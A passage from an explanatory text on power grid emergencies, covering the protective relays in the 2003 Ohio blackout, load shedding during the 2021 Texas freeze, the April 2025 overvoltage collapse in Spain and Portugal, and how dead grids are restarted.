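The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also worried that fear of lawsuits or retaliation might make operators hesitate to cut people off. It recommended protecting anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines. This is sensible, because a deliberate cut visibly harms some customers to prevent a blackout that nobody then sees. But there is little sign that fear of lawsuits mattered in Ohio that afternoon, since the operators had the authority to shed load but didn't know they needed to.

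### Relays that took an overload for a short circuit

The Sammis–Star line failed because of a backup relay. Power lines have relays that disconnect them after a short circuit. Some also have a "zone 3" relay, which covers more distant faults in case the relays closer to those faults fail. The zone 3 relay divides the line's voltage by its current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally means a fault.

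A heavily loaded line on a weak grid can give the same result. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current rises by 50%, the relay's figure drops to 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60% of normal, even though nothing has touched the line. The relay on the Sammis–Star line disconnected it while it was overloaded but still working, which cut the last main route for power into northern Ohio from the southeast.

Over the next five minutes, relays of this kind disconnected 13 more important lines in Ohio and Michigan. Every relay worked as its owner had set it. The investigators concluded that these relays greatly widened and sped up the blackout, though they did not cause it. Without them, an overloaded line might have lasted 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something. One smaller line lasted about 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal limit. The extra time might have let somebody shed load, though the previous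 two hours make it hard to be confident that anyone would have.

By 4:13 p.m., seven minutes after Sammis–Star failed, 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. Automatic relays shed roughly 25,000 megawatts of demand in the last few minutes, but in most places power was surging back and forth too violently for this to help. It did help in most of New England and eastern Canada's Maritime Provinces, which had separated from the rest of the grid with nearly enough generation of their own. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

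NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, then required FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order. The task force's most important recommendation was to make reliability standards compulsory. Companies had until then followed them voluntarily. The standards were compulsory by the time of the 2021 crisis in Texas.

### Texas had nine minutes and used about half

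Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with only small connections to neighbouring grids. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and NERC, describes the grid's near-collapse almost minute by minute.

On the evening of 14 February, as an Arctic front arrived, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. Power stations then began to fail in large numbers. Shortly after midnight the frequency started to fall, and ERCOT first called on large customers who had agreed to reduce their demand in an emergency. At 1:20 a.m. it began to cut off everyone else:

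| Time, 15 February | Frequency | Total load shedding ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Rising towards 60 Hz | 10,500 MW |

The first cut seemed to work, and at 1:26 the frequency was back at 60 Hz. Then more power stations failed, including five that took away 1,712 megawatts in five minutes. At 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on the protective relays of many generators. It stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for the full nine minutes, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was still running, and the whole Texas grid could have gone dark.

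FERC and NERC judged that the operators had acted correctly. With hindsight, a larger first cut would have been safer, because spare capacity was still below the emergency level when the frequency recovered at 1:26. But the operators could not have known how many more power stations were about to fail.

Automatic load shedding was their last protection, and the frequency came within 0.004 Hz of triggering it, though a few relays did operate and disconnected 276 megawatts. The first block would have removed about 5% of demand. That might have saved the grid, but it might also have removed too much load in some places, raised the voltage there and caused more generators to disconnect.

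The nine-minute timer matters as much as anything the operators did. In Ohio in 2003, the backup relays on the lines typically had a delay of a second or two, and some had none, so nobody could intervene once the cascade started. In Texas, the generators' relays also protected expensive equipment, but their owners had set them to tolerate a moderately low frequency for several minutes. That left time for people to give three large orders and for local companies to carry them out.

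### The grid survived, but the cuts lasted three days

Many power stations were still out of service after the frequency recovered. For more than two days an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, nearly half of Texas's record winter demand. By the evening of 15 February ERCOT had raised the cuts to 20,000 megawatts, and it did not order the last customers reconnected until shortly before midnight on 17 February. As with the London Metal Exchange's nickel market, the length of the halt depended on events that the people who ordered it could not speed up.

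The same storm hit two neighbouring grid operators, which also lost many power stations but needed to cut at most 3,418 megawatts between them, and only for a few hours at a time. They could import electricity from states farther east, nearly 13,000 megawatts at the peak. In 2003 similar connections had carried the cascade from Ohio to New York. Texas was largely protected from failures on other grids, but it could import very little electricity when its own power stations failed.

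More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the storm. Most of the deaths were linked to the power cuts, and the causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions made worse by the cold. A grandmother and three children died when their house caught fire while they were using the fireplace to keep warm. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

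A house without electricity is in a safe state for an hour or two on a cold night, but it may not be after two days. Load shedding plans rely on rotation to keep each household's outage short, and in Texas rotation mostly broke down.

A simple example helps to explain why. Suppose that hospitals, police stations and other critical customers account for 40% of demand (an invented figure), and that the grid operator has to keep another 25% connected so that the automatic relays have something to disconnect in an emergency. The customers who make up the remaining 35% have to share the cuts. If the operator needs to cut 14% of demand, each of them is without power for two hours in every five. At 28%, it is four hours in every five. The cuts ERCOT ordered on 15 and 16 February ranged from 14% to 28% of demand, and at least 25% was set aside for the automatic relays.

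Local companies struggled so much to find enough districts to disconnect during the long manual shutoffs that they used some of those reserved for automatic load shedding. If the frequency had collapsed again, the relays would have had fewer customers left to disconnect.

### Gas needs electricity and power stations need gas

Many Texas power stations burn gas, and the load shedding also cut off electricity to some of the gas wells and processing plants that supplied them. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers, so local power companies could disconnect them like any other customer. Less gas then reached the power stations, more of them had to reduce their output, and ERCOT had to keep more customers disconnected.

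Nobody knows how much this feedback added. Ice and wind were also bringing down power lines, and wells had begun to freeze a week earlier, before any load shedding. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average. Across the whole storm area, frozen equipment caused 44% of the failures at power stations and gas supply problems caused 27%. So load shedding probably made the shortage worse without being its main cause.

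That part of the harm would also have been easy to prevent with a better list. The state's application form for critical status excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. ERCOT ordered the cuts but did not choose which districts to disconnect, and it did not anticipate that its orders would reduce its own fuel supply. Perrow described hidden connections of this kind, but anyone could have found this one by comparing a map of gas facilities with a list of electricity customers.

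None of this makes the load shedding a mistake, because without it ERCOT might have faced a black start in the middle of the storm, with the same frozen equipment and shortage of gas. Even the stations meant to begin a black start can freeze or run out of fuel. ERCOT's list of 60 improvements, published that July, included making black start more reliable.

### What Texas changed in 2021

The state legislature responded with Senate Bill 3, which became law in June 2021. It required officials to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas that feeds it, and to write rules for treating gas facilities as critical customers. A facility could get this protection only if it had prepared to keep running in bad weather. The law also required at least one load shedding drill each summer and one each winter, and a check on whether companies had followed their plans.

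Other changes were meant to prevent the shortage itself. In October 2021 the Texas utility regulator ordered power stations to take basic precautions by 1 December, such as putting up windbreaks, repairing insulation and enclosing exposed sensors. They also had to make "best efforts" to fix whatever had failed the previous winter. The federal regulator, FERC, called for stronger cold-weather rules across the industry in *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*, its announcement of the joint findings.

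After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators recommended preparing power stations for winter. Ten years later, 81% of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures that the stations' owners said their equipment could handle. About 82% of the companies that had sent ERCOT declarations of winter readiness had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. The inspections that Senate Bill 3 introduced are therefore probably more useful than another round of declarations.

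Adding gas facilities to the critical list also leaves fewer customers to share the cuts. In another shortage as large as that of 2021, the remaining households could be without power for even longer at a time. Longer lists therefore make it more important to prevent shortages by keeping power stations running.

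## Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: how protective disconnections spread a blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The day was mild and sunny, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 megawatts of surplus power when the voltage on its main lines rose too high and power stations disconnected one after another. The blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

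ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. Most of the times and figures below come from the panel's press slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from Power Magazine's detailed account of the report, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

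### Voltage and reactive power

Equipment works badly when the voltage is too low, and voltage that is too high can break through insulation and destroy electronics. Power stations, transformers and rooftop solar panels therefore have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage passes a set level. This makes sense for the owner, because a solar farm that disconnects before its electronics burn out can soon start again.

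Grid operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that does no useful work. It flows into the magnetic field of a motor or the electric field around a power line, and back, many times a second. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage.

A high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is switched on, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much but produces about the same amount. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage, so a grid can be in danger even when none of its lines is close to overloaded.

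Spain had three main ways to absorb the surplus reactive power. Conventional power stations could adjust how much they absorbed. Staff could connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only by hand. Wind and solar plants also absorbed some, but Spanish rules fixed the ratio between the amount they absorbed and their output. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units if it cut its output to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high.

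### Half an hour of oscillations

Spain's voltage problems began before the day of the blackout. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, describes repeated breaches of the voltage limits and frequent disconnections as symptoms of a systemic problem. Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez found voltage instability during the previous week as well as that morning (*The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*).

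From 12:03 p.m., power and voltage swung up and down about every 1.6 seconds for five minutes. The panel traced the swings to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. From 12:19, distant parts of the European grid moved against each other in a slower swing, about once every five seconds, for three minutes.

Grid operators in Spain and France responded by reducing Spain's exports, reconnecting lines inside Spain and changing how a direct-current link between the two countries worked. The swings died down, but less power was now spread across more lines, which raised the voltage.

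The voltage had also dipped during the swings, and operators had disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it. At 12:32 Spain had only about 58% of its reactor capacity connected. The rest was available, but staff needed time to choose which reactors to use and connect them.

The operators' response was defensible, because they had to stop the swings and at 12:32 the voltage was still below 420,000 volts (420 kV), the normal European upper limit for these lines. But it had used up some of the voltage margin they would soon need.

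### From normal operation to collapse in 84 seconds

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The voltage began to rise as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, along with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW of solar generation |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnected in five provinces |
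| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected, and the grid collapsed |

Small solar installations made matters worse during the first minute. Local grids' demand on the main grid rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop panels were disconnecting. Neither the national operator nor the local grid companies could monitor or control most of these panels.

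Generators across mainland Europe normally turn in step. As Spain lost power stations, the generators still running there and in Portugal slowed and fell behind the rest, and relays on the lines to France disconnected the two countries from the French grid. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), protective devices stopped the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe, and the blackout reached only a small area of southern France, very briefly.

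The direct-current link kept sending power to France while Spain and Portugal were running out of it, because the link's controls held its flow constant.

### Why each disconnection endangered the next power station

When a solar farm disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power from the grid. Some of the lines that had carried its output also carried less power. Both effects raised the voltage at the power stations still connected.

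For example, imagine five power stations that disconnect at 435, 436, 437, 438 and 439 kV, and suppose each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. At 434 kV, all five keep running. If a small disturbance then raises the voltage to 435 kV, the first station disconnects and the voltage rises to 437 kV. The second and third stations then disconnect, which raises it to 441 kV, and the last two follow. But if other equipment absorbed enough reactive power to limit each rise to 0.5 kV, the voltage would stop at 435.5 kV and four of the five stations would keep running.

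These numbers are invented, but Spain's real margins were about as narrow. Most of Europe keeps such lines between 380 and 420 kV, while Spain allowed them to reach 435 kV at times. Its power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the gap between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which stations could disconnect was at most 5 kV. A 420 kV limit would have left a gap of 15 to 20 kV.

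At least ten disconnections broke the requirements, according to T&D World. The panel found some devices that were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than required, and others that had no delay to let a brief spike pass. In Texas, by contrast, many generators' relays allowed a low frequency for nine minutes before disconnecting, which gave people time to save the grid.

The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last group before 12:33:19 disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the plants' owners had no fault records to provide. Clocks at different sites also disagreed slightly, so the exact order of events is uncertain. This leaves some doubt about individual steps in the sequence, but much less about the overall pattern, because the voltage kept rising as the plants disconnected.

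*Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026), a blog post, reprints a passage from the panel's report that shows how poorly existing measures suited such a fast event. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no voltage violation on that scale.

Each owner in Spain had decided in advance when to stop its own part of the system, but nobody had decided to stop all of it. The same was true when market makers withdrew during the flash crash of 2010.

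### Load shedding could not fix the voltage

As power stations disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic relays in both countries began to cut off electricity users, including pumps and whole districts. The panel concluded that the relays worked as the rules required but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had prepared for a shortage of power and excessive voltage caused this collapse.

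By then the grid had both a power shortage and high voltage. Cutting off customers, known as load shedding, helps with a shortage, but it also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The Spanish government's committee of inquiry concluded in June 2025 that load shedding may have contributed to the voltage rise, according to the energy news site Enlit.

The panel did not go that far in its summary of the causes, though it did list a further loss of reactive power absorption by customers and generators. Load shedding may well have raised the voltage a little, but it did not start the cascade, because it began only after the three large losses of generation.

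Load shedding can also worsen the shortage it is meant to relieve. If a district uses 50 megawatts and its rooftop solar produces 60, disconnecting it deprives the grid of 10 megawatts. The panel recommended "reverse-power blocking", which prevents relays from disconnecting a district that is sending power to the grid.

More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but heavier spinning generators would not have been enough. Heavier generators have more *inertia*, so they slow down more gradually when power is short. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe when the grid had more inertia, although some people blamed the blackout on a lack of it.

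### Who was responsible?

The panel declined to assign legal responsibility and found no single cause. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote its description of a "perfect storm of multiple factors", which fits the evidence. The reactors were slow, the solar farms absorbed less just when the grid needed them to absorb more, and some protective devices acted too early. Fixing one of these problems might have prevented the blackout.

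When Sara Aagesen, Spain's minister responsible for energy, presented the government's findings in June 2025, she blamed both poor planning by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and several generators that failed to perform as required, according to pv magazine. She also said that earlier action on voltage could have kept the grid from reaching the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025).

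Red Eléctrica blamed the generators. Its own report that month (Red Eléctrica, 2025) argued that static equipment such as reactors cannot replace the continuous voltage control that certain power stations must provide. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) said that the official reports showed the company "did not fail". It cited at least nine incorrect disconnections, and simulations in which the blackout did not happen if several conventional power stations absorbed more reactive power.

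The panel found that several large conventional generators provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. But the rules did not specify how the generators should respond to rapid changes, and the generators lost no money if they fell short.

In a statement that Strategic Energy published, renewable energy associations said the law had not allowed their plants to take part in voltage control. This is a good answer to the charge that wind and solar farms did nothing about the rising voltage, but it does not excuse any plant that disconnected too early.

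Red Eléctrica's claim that it did not fail goes further than the panel's findings. The panel did not judge anyone's conduct, and several of the weaknesses it listed concerned how the grid was run, such as the manually operated reactors and the thin reserves for controlling voltage. A company can follow every rule and still leave too little margin. The authorities that set the rules also deserve some of the blame, because the rules let the voltage approach the level at which power stations disconnect.

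The blackout also fed a political argument about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Chris Rosslowe of Ember, a think tank that favours clean power, said that reliance on renewables was not the cause, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). That is mostly right, since wind and solar farms can help control voltage if the rules allow it. But the way Spain ran them and the sudden drops in their output also mattered.

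Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, is now deciding who broke the rules. In October 2026 it expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC had worked out the first fines by 3 December. These fines are for minor breaches and have a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three companies face the most serious accusations, including Iberdrola, a large electricity producer, and Redeia, which owns Red Eléctrica.

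### What the panel recommended, and what has changed

Several of the panel's recommendations would make power stations less likely to disconnect when the grid needs them:

- *Check the settings.* Grid operators should verify the voltage limits and delays on protective devices. This includes shared transformers, because a solar farm that can tolerate 440 kV is no help if the transformer connecting it to the grid disconnects sooner.
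- *Investigate small failures.* When a plant disconnects unexpectedly on an ordinary day, operators should find out why before the same fault contributes to a blackout.
- *Make small solar installations tougher.* New technical requirements should let rooftop panels stay connected through short periods of high voltage.
- *Restore the margin.* Spain should keep its main lines between 380 and 420 kV.

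The panel recommended that defence plans, the automatic measures meant to save a failing grid, include systems that detect rapid voltage changes and act on them before the usual protections fail. It also recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors and regular joint drills for grid operators and power producers. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

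Spain's most visible progress has been on voltage control. It changed its rules on 12 June 2025 so that renewable plants could help control voltage. By April 2026, according to Red Eléctrica, plants with a total capacity of 12,500 megawatts were providing the new service. Renewable plants, waste plants and plants that produce both heat and power made up 4,500 megawatts of that total. The company said it had also proposed changes to several operating procedures, but it did not list any completed change to protection settings or load shedding.

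Stabilising the grid has also been expensive. In November 2026 the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because the company relied so heavily on gas-fired power stations to keep the grid stable, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

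## How a dead power grid is restarted

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Restoring all the main lines then took almost 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain. Restarting a grid is slow because nearly every power station needs electricity before it can produce any. For the first few hours, the restored part of the grid is also so small that one mistake can shut it down again.

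### Why power stations need electricity to start

Gas and coal power stations normally need electricity from the grid to start. In a gas-fired station, an electric motor has to spin the turbine before it can run on its own fuel, and the pumps, valves and control computers need electricity too. A coal plant also needs it for large fans and the mills that grind the coal. Most wind and solar farms can't start without the grid either, because their electronics follow the timing of an alternating current that is already there.

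Nuclear plants add to the work of a restart because they need power from the grid to cool their reactors even after shutting down. Four Spanish reactors were running when the grid failed on 28 April 2025. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that all four shut down safely and that emergency generators ran their cooling systems. The reactors supplied no power for the restart. According to the timeline in the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, every nuclear plant had a secure outside supply by 2:46 p.m., about half an hour before the first fuel-burning unit rejoined the grid.

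A black start begins with stations that can start without power from the grid, mainly hydroelectric ones. Water turns the turbine once someone opens the gate, and a battery or small diesel generator can power the other equipment needed to start. Some gas-fired stations also keep a diesel generator big enough to start one turbine.

### The first generator and the first line

Operators first divide the dead grid into *islands*, sections that run with no connection to the rest. If they left every switch closed, the first generator to start would have to supply the whole country's demand and would stop at once. Ortiz Noval's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, written for the Spanish distribution company e-distribución, describes how the grid operator divided its network into small islands while hydroelectric stations prepared to start.

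When the whole grid is down, a power station has to start without power from the grid. It may fail for simple reasons, such as a flat battery or a diesel engine that nobody has run for months, so operators plan to use several stations at once.

Next, the station has to send power to a larger station that can't start alone, and the line between them can push the voltage too high. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, as they did in Spain before the blackout, and the first line in a black start carries almost no load. A 400 kV line 100 kilometres long produces roughly 60 megavars of reactive power, while a 100-megawatt hydroelectric generator might absorb 30 or 40. If operators connected the two at full voltage, the voltage would climb until a relay disconnected the line or some equipment failed.

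Operators can avoid this problem in several ways. They can start with lower-voltage lines, since a 220 kV line of the same length produces only about 14 megavars. They can connect a shunt reactor or some customers first. They can also run the generator below its normal voltage. A line's reactive power falls with the square of the voltage, so at 80% of normal voltage the 400 kV line produces 64% as much, or about 38 megavars.

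Switching on a transformer is another hazard, because it can briefly draw several times its normal current. This surge may set off a relay meant to detect short circuits, much as an overload did in Ohio in 2003. Engineers can avoid the surge by connecting the line and the transformer while the generator is still at zero voltage, then raising the voltage slowly.

Even with power, the larger station needs time to warm up. Spain's first fuel-burning unit joined the grid at 3:14 p.m., more than two and a half hours after the collapse. By 9:20 p.m. there were 13, and by 3:09 a.m. there were 31.

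### Why customers return in small blocks

Operators need to reconnect some customers almost immediately, because most large generators run badly with nothing to supply. The first people to get their power back are therefore those near the power stations that start first. According to *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), by the Portuguese grid operator REN, the company first restored supply around the two stations that had started, while its staff prepared to give priority to hospitals, security forces, airports and other transport.

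Too many customers at once will stop the generators. Each new block draws on their spinning energy and slows them down until their turbines get more water or fuel. Suppose that each megawatt of running generators stores 4 megajoules of spinning energy, and that the turbines take one second to respond. (A megajoule is one megawatt for one second.) On a European grid, which runs at 50 Hz, the frequency at the end of that second is

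f = 50 × √(1 − B ÷ 4G)

where *B* is the block of new demand and *G* is the capacity of the generators running, both in megawatts. The formula has a square root because the energy of a spinning machine depends on the square of its speed.

| Generators running | Block added | Spinning energy used in one second | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 25 MW | 6.25% | 48.4 Hz |
| 500 MW | 25 MW | 1.25% | 49.7 Hz |
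| 500 MW | 100 MW | 5% | 48.7 Hz |
| 2,000 MW | 100 MW | 1.25% | 49.7 Hz |

Spain's automatic relays start cutting off customers at 49 Hz, and its generators only have to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz. A 25-megawatt block of demand is therefore too large for the smallest island in the table, but the next one can easily take it. Water turbines often take longer than a second to respond, so the first blocks reconnected in practice may have to be smaller still.

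Ortiz Noval writes that the first steps in Spain were 25 or 50 megawatts, and that the permitted steps grew as the islands became more stable. This kind of growth is very slow at first. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. An island that starts at 500 megawatts and grows 5% every ten minutes would need 81 steps, or 13 and a half hours, to reach that level. Growing several islands at once can be faster, but failures cause delays. e-distribución had reconnected 1% of its customers by 2 p.m. and half of them by about 10 p.m.

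The size of a block is also hard to predict. Fridges, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, but after several hours without power they all start together. A district might normally use 10 megawatts, 6 of them for appliances that each run a third of the time. When the power returns, those appliances draw 18 megawatts and the district draws 22. If an operator with 500 megawatts of generators running expected a block of such districts to add 50 megawatts, they would expect the frequency to dip to 49.4 Hz. The block would actually draw 110 megawatts and pull the frequency down to 48.6 Hz, low enough for the relays to cut people off again. The surge fades as the appliances return to their normal cycles. It was probably modest on a mild April day, but would be much worse in a Texas cold snap.

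Rooftop solar causes the opposite error. Panels reconnect by themselves some minutes after the voltage returns, so a district that first drew 10 megawatts may soon draw none, or send power back. The island then has too much power and its generators speed up. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel on the Iberian blackout found that renewable generation nobody could control made islands hard to keep stable. The panel asked for clear rules on when small solar installations may reconnect during a restart.

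### Matching and joining the islands

Small islands are fragile, so operators join them once they are stable. The voltage and frequency on the two sides must nearly match, and the peaks of the two alternating currents must arrive at the same moment. If one island runs at 50 Hz and the other at 50.1 Hz, the peaks line up once every ten seconds, and the switch should close then. Five seconds later the peaks are exactly opposed, and the voltage across the switch is twice the islands' normal voltage. Closing the switch at that point could damage generators and would probably black out both islands.

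Somebody also has to decide which station controls the frequency of the joined island. If two stations try to hold it at exactly 50 Hz, slight differences between their instruments can make one raise its output while the other cuts back. The panel wanted grid operators, distributors and power producers to practise this "frequency master" role together.

In Spain, operators began joining the islands at 5:49 p.m. by connecting the one around the river Duero to the one in the Basque Country. By 7:53 p.m. the main islands formed a single grid. Many customers still had no power, because the main lines can carry electricity before there is enough generation for everyone, and distributors then have to reconnect each district.

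### How Spain and Portugal came back

These are the main steps, in Spanish time, from ENTSO-E (2025) and the Spanish government:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33 p.m. | The grids collapsed |
| 12:44 p.m. | France sent power into the Basque Country |
| 1:04 p.m. | Morocco sent power into southern Spain |
| 1:07 p.m. | The first Spanish customers, with 31 MW of demand, got power in Irún |
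| 1:35 p.m. | France sent power into Catalonia |
| 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. | Portugal's two self-starting stations succeeded after failed attempts |
| 6:36 p.m. | The first line from Spain to Portugal reopened |
| About 10:30 p.m. | Spain had restored nearly half its demand |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's main grid was complete |
| About 4:00 a.m. | Spain's main grid was complete |
| 7:00 a.m. | Spain had restored 99.95% of its demand |

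The French grid had kept running, so Spain had French power 11 minutes after the collapse. Spain therefore restarted mainly from its neighbours' grids and added self-starting stations later, while Portugal did the reverse (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). France could supply 700 megawatts within minutes of reconnecting and later as much as 2,000, according to Linnert and colleagues.

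How much power Morocco supplied is less clear. The Spanish government records 100 megawatts at the start, while Linnert and colleagues, writing two weeks after the blackout, gave 900. The larger figure may be a later maximum. Moroccan help continued until 2:18 a.m. but did not run smoothly. An unexpected disconnection brought down the southern island early in the afternoon, and operators had to restart it. Restoration in Andalusia was still behind the rest of e-distribución's area the next morning.

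Spain's own black starts had mixed results. Hydroelectric plants formed islands around the Duero, in Galicia, and in Asturias and Cantabria, though the government's public report removes the names of most power stations. By 3:30 p.m. eight islands based on self-starting stations were running, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Other attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. The panel found that some units were hard to start and some islands were hard to keep stable.

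Portugal's only neighbour on the grid, Spain, was also dark, so Portugal depended on two of its own power stations. These were Tapada do Outeiro, a 990-megawatt gas-fired station that restored power to parts of Greater Porto (REN, 2025), and Castelo de Bode, a 159-megawatt hydroelectric station farther south. The first to restart successfully took more than three and a half hours, whereas Spain had restored power to its first customers after 34 minutes. Once Spain could send power across the border, Portugal finished restoring its grid in less than six hours. REN's *National grid stabilised* (2025) gives the finishing time as just before 11:30 p.m. local time, which agrees with ENTSO-E's figure.

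Reconnecting the last customers took longer than the headline times suggest. Red Eléctrica (2025) emphasised that 99.95% of demand was restored by 7 a.m. the next day, but e-distribución put its own figure at 99% at 11 a.m., and the government counted supply as fully restored only at 2:36 p.m., 26 hours after the collapse. The electricity market stayed suspended for the rest of that day.

Still, Heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the recovery was considered a masterstroke for an outage of this size. That seems fair for Spain, which recovered overnight even though many of its own black starts failed. But Spain also had two neighbours with working grids, which operators planning a restart can't count on.

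### When both contracted stations failed

South Australia had paid two power stations to be ready to restart its grid, and on 28 September 2016 neither could do it. That afternoon, tornadoes brought down major power lines, several wind farms cut their output, and the main link to neighbouring Victoria overloaded and disconnected. About 850,000 customers lost power.

In its 2017 final report on the blackout, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, described failures at two stations that had passed earlier tests. At Quarantine, a gas-fired station in Adelaide, staff started a small turbine but could not use it to start a much larger one. AEMO traced this to the order in which operators had switched on the equipment. At Mintaro, farther north, the diesel generator that should have started the turbine broke down.

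So the operators restarted the state's grid from Victoria, using the same link whose loss had completed the collapse. The first customers had power again in less than three hours. By midnight the operators had restored 80% to 90% of the demand they could reach. The rest had to wait for repairs to the broken lines, in some places until 11 October.

Spain could restart its grid even if several black starts failed, because it had planned for seven restart zones and had links to two working grids. South Australia had two black-start stations, both of which failed, and one usable link, to Victoria. If the tornadoes had also disabled that link, operators would have had to repair it or one of the stations before restoring power to anyone.

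### Telephones, batteries, fuel and people

A restart takes thousands of small steps, and staff in different companies agree on many of them by telephone. During the Iberian restart, the grid operators' voice systems worked, but those of some distributors and power stations failed. Control room staff who can't reach a power station don't know whether it is ready to supply another block of customers, and can only wait or send somebody there.

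Substations need batteries to work their switches and send data to the control room. The batteries run down after some hours, so a slow restart becomes harder. In Andalusia, e-distribución staff had to visit substations that had lost their remote links but still had enough backup power to operate. The company had almost 90 people in its control centres and about 750 in the field, and they carried out around 25,500 switching operations. Diesel generators need fuel deliveries, and a power cut can interrupt the gas supply, as happened in Texas.

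The panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours without relying on public telephone networks. This would have covered the rebuilding of Spain's main grid with about eight hours to spare, but it would not be enough for a restart that takes several days.

Companies can't shut down a country's grid to test whether it will restart, so they test parts of the process. They can disconnect a station from the grid, start it without outside power and use it to power a stretch of line. The panel wanted realistic tests every three years, with the generators in different operating modes and with real demand such as pumps or batteries. It also wanted joint training at least that often. Digital Substation adds that a station needs a new test after significant changes to its voltage control or protective devices. A similar rule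 for software might have saved Knight Capital.

Joint exercises matter because a station's own test may not show whether the local distributor's telephones work. Endesa's companies had rehearsed their procedures in simulations before April 2025, so the staff at least knew the order of the steps.

### Great Britain's deadline of 31 December 2026

NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* requires the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, to be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. The UK government has given NESO until the end of 2026 to meet this requirement, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, is monitoring progress.

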